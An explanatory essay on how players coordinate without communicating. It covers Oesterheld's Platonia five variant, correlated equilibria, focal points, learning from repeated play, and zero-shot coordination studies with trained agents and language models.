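In Oesterheld's variant of Platonia five, Platonia lists the participants from 1 to 20 and prints each person's number on the back of their letter. Before turning the letters over, all twenty can adopt the same rule, such as "reply if your number is between 1 and 5". Exactly five people then reply, so the group always wins, rather than about 20% of the time when they randomise. Each player's chance of getting $1 billion rises from 5% to 25%.

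Once everyone expects the others to follow the rule, nobody gains by breaking it. If number 3 stays silent, only four people reply and number 3 loses $1 billion. If number 14 replies, there are six replies and nobody wins, so number 14 still gets nothing. Even a player who feels no connection with the others therefore has no reason to break the rule.

Choosing the rule is harder, because any set of five numbers would work equally well. Exact copies can pick any set, such as 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12, and be confident that the others will pick it too. Players who are less alike should look for a set that stands out. Oesterheld suggests 1 to 5, but 16 to 20 also stands out a little. If each player independently has a 90% chance of choosing the lowest five numbers and a 10% chance of choosing the highest five, the players win only about 46% of the time. If both sets are equally likely, they win about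 25% of the time, hardly better than having no numbers.

The result also depends on when the players choose a rule. Before they see their numbers, every set of five gives each player the same 25% chance of being included, as long as nobody suspects where they are on the list. Afterwards, player 14 may feel that 11 to 15 is the natural set, while player 20 prefers 16 to 20. A player who looks for a rule that includes their own number has evidence that the others are doing the same, and if they all find one, all twenty reply. An updateless player would follow the rule they would have chosen before seeing their number.

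### A shared random signal

Oesterheld mentions that it would help even more if each player received a recommendation to reply or stay silent, with a guarantee that exactly five people would be told to reply. The players then wouldn't have to choose a set of numbers.

This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution P, which the players know, and tells each player only their own part. P is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. With two players, this means that for every action a that the device might recommend to Ann, and every alternative a′,

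Σ P(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a) u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's actions. The same must hold for Bob.

The condition for a dependency equilibrium is almost the same, but has P(b | a′) on the right-hand side because Ann's choice of a′ would be evidence about Bob. In a correlated equilibrium, her evidence about Bob comes from her own recommendation, and disobeying it doesn't change the recommendation Bob received. Correlated equilibrium therefore doesn't require the players to think alike or use evidential reasoning.

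Suppose the device picks five of Platonia's twenty players at random. A player told to reply expects exactly four others to reply, and gets $1 billion by obeying and nothing by disobeying. A player told to stay silent gets nothing either way. Each player has a 25% chance of winning. In the volunteer's dilemma, players have a stronger reason to obey, since anyone who disobeys ends up with less.

Players could also use a public event as the device. Those who have already seen their numbers might find it easier to accept "the first five numbers from 1 to 20 in tomorrow's lottery" than "1 to 5", since nobody yet knows who will benefit from the lottery. But they would all have to think of the same lottery, and they would still need player numbers to know who had been picked. Oesterheld expects that direct recommendations will usually be unavailable. Civilisations too far apart to observe the same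 events couldn't use a lottery either.

### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York City but can't communicate. Any place will do if they both choose it, and many of the people he asked chose Grand Central Station.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later showed that people answer differently when they need to match someone. When asked simply to name a year or an English city, many people gave the year they were born or their home town. When the researchers offered to pay people for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner, most chose 1990, the year of the experiment, and London.

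Standard game theory has trouble explaining this success. Each player has a reason to say London only if they expect their partner to say it, and the partner is in the same position. Knowing that both are rational doesn't give either player a reason to expect the other to say London. In *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, Colman (2003) argues that the standard view of rationality can't explain how people choose focal points, although they do it easily.

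Superrational players have additional evidence about what the others will choose, because an option that stands out to one of them is likely to stand out to others who think alike. Oesterheld considers this evidence helpful but not decisive. A player who expects most of the others to choose the focal point, for any reason, already does best by choosing it too.

Michael Bacharach and Sugden tried to derive focal points from the ways in which players describe their options. For example, suppose two players must pick the same block from a set of nine blue blocks and one red one, and can't tell the blue blocks apart. There are three instructions they could both follow:

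| Instruction | Chance that they match |
|---|---|
| Pick the red block | 100% |
| Pick a blue block | 11% |
| Pick any block | 10% |

If each player looks for the instruction that would work best for both, they will pick the red block, even if neither prefers red. They only need to notice the same features. A colour-blind player sees ten identical blocks, and if one blue block has a scratch, two blocks stand out instead of one.

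Small differences in the burden of acting can single out a person in the same way. Oesterheld observes that when someone asks for a window to be opened, people often expect whoever is sitting closest to do it. The difference in effort is trivial, but it breaks the tie. In the volunteer's dilemma, suppose volunteering lowers one player's own payoff by 0.99 and any other volunteer's by 1. The total payoff is 99.01 if that player alone volunteers and 99 if any other single player does, so u* now depends on who acts.

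This works only if everyone knows who has the lowest cost. If players know only their own costs, each could act when that cost is below some limit. Players with lower costs would then do the work, but nobody would know how many others were below the limit, so too many or too few might act.

Conventions can also be focal points. When two drivers meet on a road, for example, the law of their country settles which side they keep to. But as Oesterheld points out, someone who meets a member of an unknown society in a narrow alley has no such law or custom to rely on. Oesterheld sees no way for the two to decide on which side to pass.

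### Learning from earlier rounds

Two people who can't coordinate in a single meeting might do better if they expected to meet again. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies repeated games between players who want the same outcome but are unsure how their partners will choose among several equally good ones. In its model, the players have no common labels for their options, so they can't use a rule such as "choose the left one". They have to treat their options alike until the history of play sets one apart.

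In the simplest case, two players each choose between two options and succeed in a round if their choices match. In the first round they can only choose at random, so they match with probability 1/2. If they fail, they will fail again if both repeat their choices or both switch. One should switch while the other stays, but they have no way to determine which of them should switch. They have to randomise again, and each new round also succeeds with probability 1/2. On average, the first match takes two rounds, and the chance of still having no match after five rounds is about 3%.

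The same method can select someone to do a job. If exactly one of two people should act each day, each can toss a coin to decide whether to act, until a day when only one does. From then on, "the person who acted yesterday" refers to just one of them. If the Platonia five were repeated and the players could see who replied, they would need about five rounds on average to produce their first group of five.

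Surprisingly, a third option makes matching easier:

| Chance of having matched by | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Round 2 | 75% | 100% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 100% |

If two players choose different options from a set of three in the first round, only one option remains that neither has tried. That option stands out to both of them, so they choose it in the second round.

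Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that players with two options may lose a match as soon as they find it. They could keep matching either by both repeating their choices forever or by both switching every round. The two plans are equally good, but if one player repeats while the other switches, they fail to match. This problem doesn't arise with three options, because a match in the first round leaves two unused options that the players can't tell apart, so only repeating is safe. With four options, or with six or more, the best plan is again not unique.

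Most people would repeat their earlier choice, but Goyal and Janssen think this shows that people already share a convention about how to treat the past. They cite the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argued that precedent alone doesn't give a rational player a reason to conform, since conforming is best only if the other player conforms too.

Even "do the same again" can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann walks east through the alley and Bob walks west, and they pass safely because each keeps to the right, Ann by the south wall and Bob by the north. On the way back, Ann keeps right again, which is now the north side. If Bob thinks of his earlier choice as keeping to the north wall, they collide, and each can say that the other changed sides. Goyal and Janssen make the same point with a more abstract example, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

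### Agents trained apart

In 2024, two driverless Waymo cars met at a narrow passage, and each waited for the other to go first. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a video of the incident as an example of a wider problem. Caution works well with human drivers who take the initiative, but two equally cautious cars can block each other.

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must cooperate without having practised together. A common training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies often develop conventions that other agents cannot interpret.

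Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated this with ten levers. Two agents score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to use one of the nine, but separately trained agents seldom learn the same one, so they score about 0.11 on average when paired. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can identify without labels, so they could all choose it and score 0.9.

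Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, leads agents to that lever by randomly relabelling the options for each partner during training. They also tried it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, by shuffling the names of the card colours. One kind of agent scored about 24 with the partner it had trained with, but only 2.5 with separately trained agents of the same kind. Other-play raised the score with separately trained agents to 15.3. In a test with twenty people, the best other-play agent averaged 15.75 and a leading self-play agent averaged 9.15.

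But relabelling doesn't always leave a single best plan. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. In each round the agents get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. After a match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating or both switching, just as in Goyal and Janssen's objection. Their expected total is 0.5 if they use the same plan and −0.5 if one repeats and the other switches.

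Treutlein and colleagues solved this by giving all developers the same function for scoring plans, so that every agent chooses the plan with the highest score. They proved that this is the best possible method when players can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. They also found it unsatisfactory because the function can be arbitrary, and they had wanted to avoid arbitrary agreements. In some cases a shared preference for simplicity might be enough, since repeating seems simpler than switching.

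In another of their games, one agent has an extra task in the last round, which distinguishes it from its partner. Under other-play, the agents use this difference to decide which of them should change levers after a failed first round. The extra task gives no reason for one agent to change rather than the other. As with the numbers on Platonia's letters, a difference between players lets them state a rule for who should act, but they still have to choose the same rule.

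Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, instead improved cooperation with unfamiliar agents and people by simulating a wide range of imperfect partners. Training with varied partners doesn't break ties, however. Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that an agent trained with partners who each favour a different one of the nine levers will learn to choose among those levers at random. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this problem by letting agents use what they are both attending to as a signal when several objects remain interchangeable.

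Language models share associations from their training, but these don't always lead them to the same choice. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to remove the wall between them so that Bob can see the animal. Partners with no convention do best by removing the wall, which earns them 5 for certain, because the light could mean either animal. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a lit bulb would usually mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it naturally meant a dog.

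The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The models acted as if they and their copies shared a natural convention, but they didn't use one consistently. A player can't reliably predict a similar partner's choice from its own when its own choice depends on accidents of wording or chance.

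The models also disagreed about which focal point to use. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another had a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. A shared written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped in several games. In the cat and dog game, it led the models to remove the wall consistently. But in repeated games, it made them too cautious to build a convention over the rounds.

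Newer models do much better when they can write and test a program before playing. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave four models up to two hours to write programs that would cooperate with independently written partners. In one kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention during play, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote separately averaged 218 points together, compared with 23 for the best of four earlier methods. Some of the programs signalled a convention, detected when a partner departed from it and then tried to establish a new one. They could do this because they had many chances to observe each other during the game.

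Chirra and colleagues also tested how much a ready-made convention helps. They gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use, and paired its programs with a bot that follows those conventions. The average score rose from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

Even without such instructions, the models share knowledge from training, and Chirra and colleagues accept that this may help them. The researchers doubt that the models had memorised solutions, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens but still outperformed the earlier methods in all of them. The models could still share a general sense of what actions usually mean, which is also a kind of shared history.

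### Players with nothing to tell them apart

Players who play only once and have no shared history, labels or signals can't use any of these methods. Distant civilisations may be in this position, and Oesterheld notes that they can't rely on social conventions.

The civilisations in Platonia five differ in features such as the mass of their suns or their number of moons. But a civilisation that knows only its own sun can't tell whether it is among the five heaviest of the twenty. It could reply only if its sun is above some chosen mass, but if the masses are independent, this is no better than replying at random. Shared reasoning can lead all twenty players to reply with a probability of 1/4, but none of them can use it to work out whether they are one of the five who should reply.
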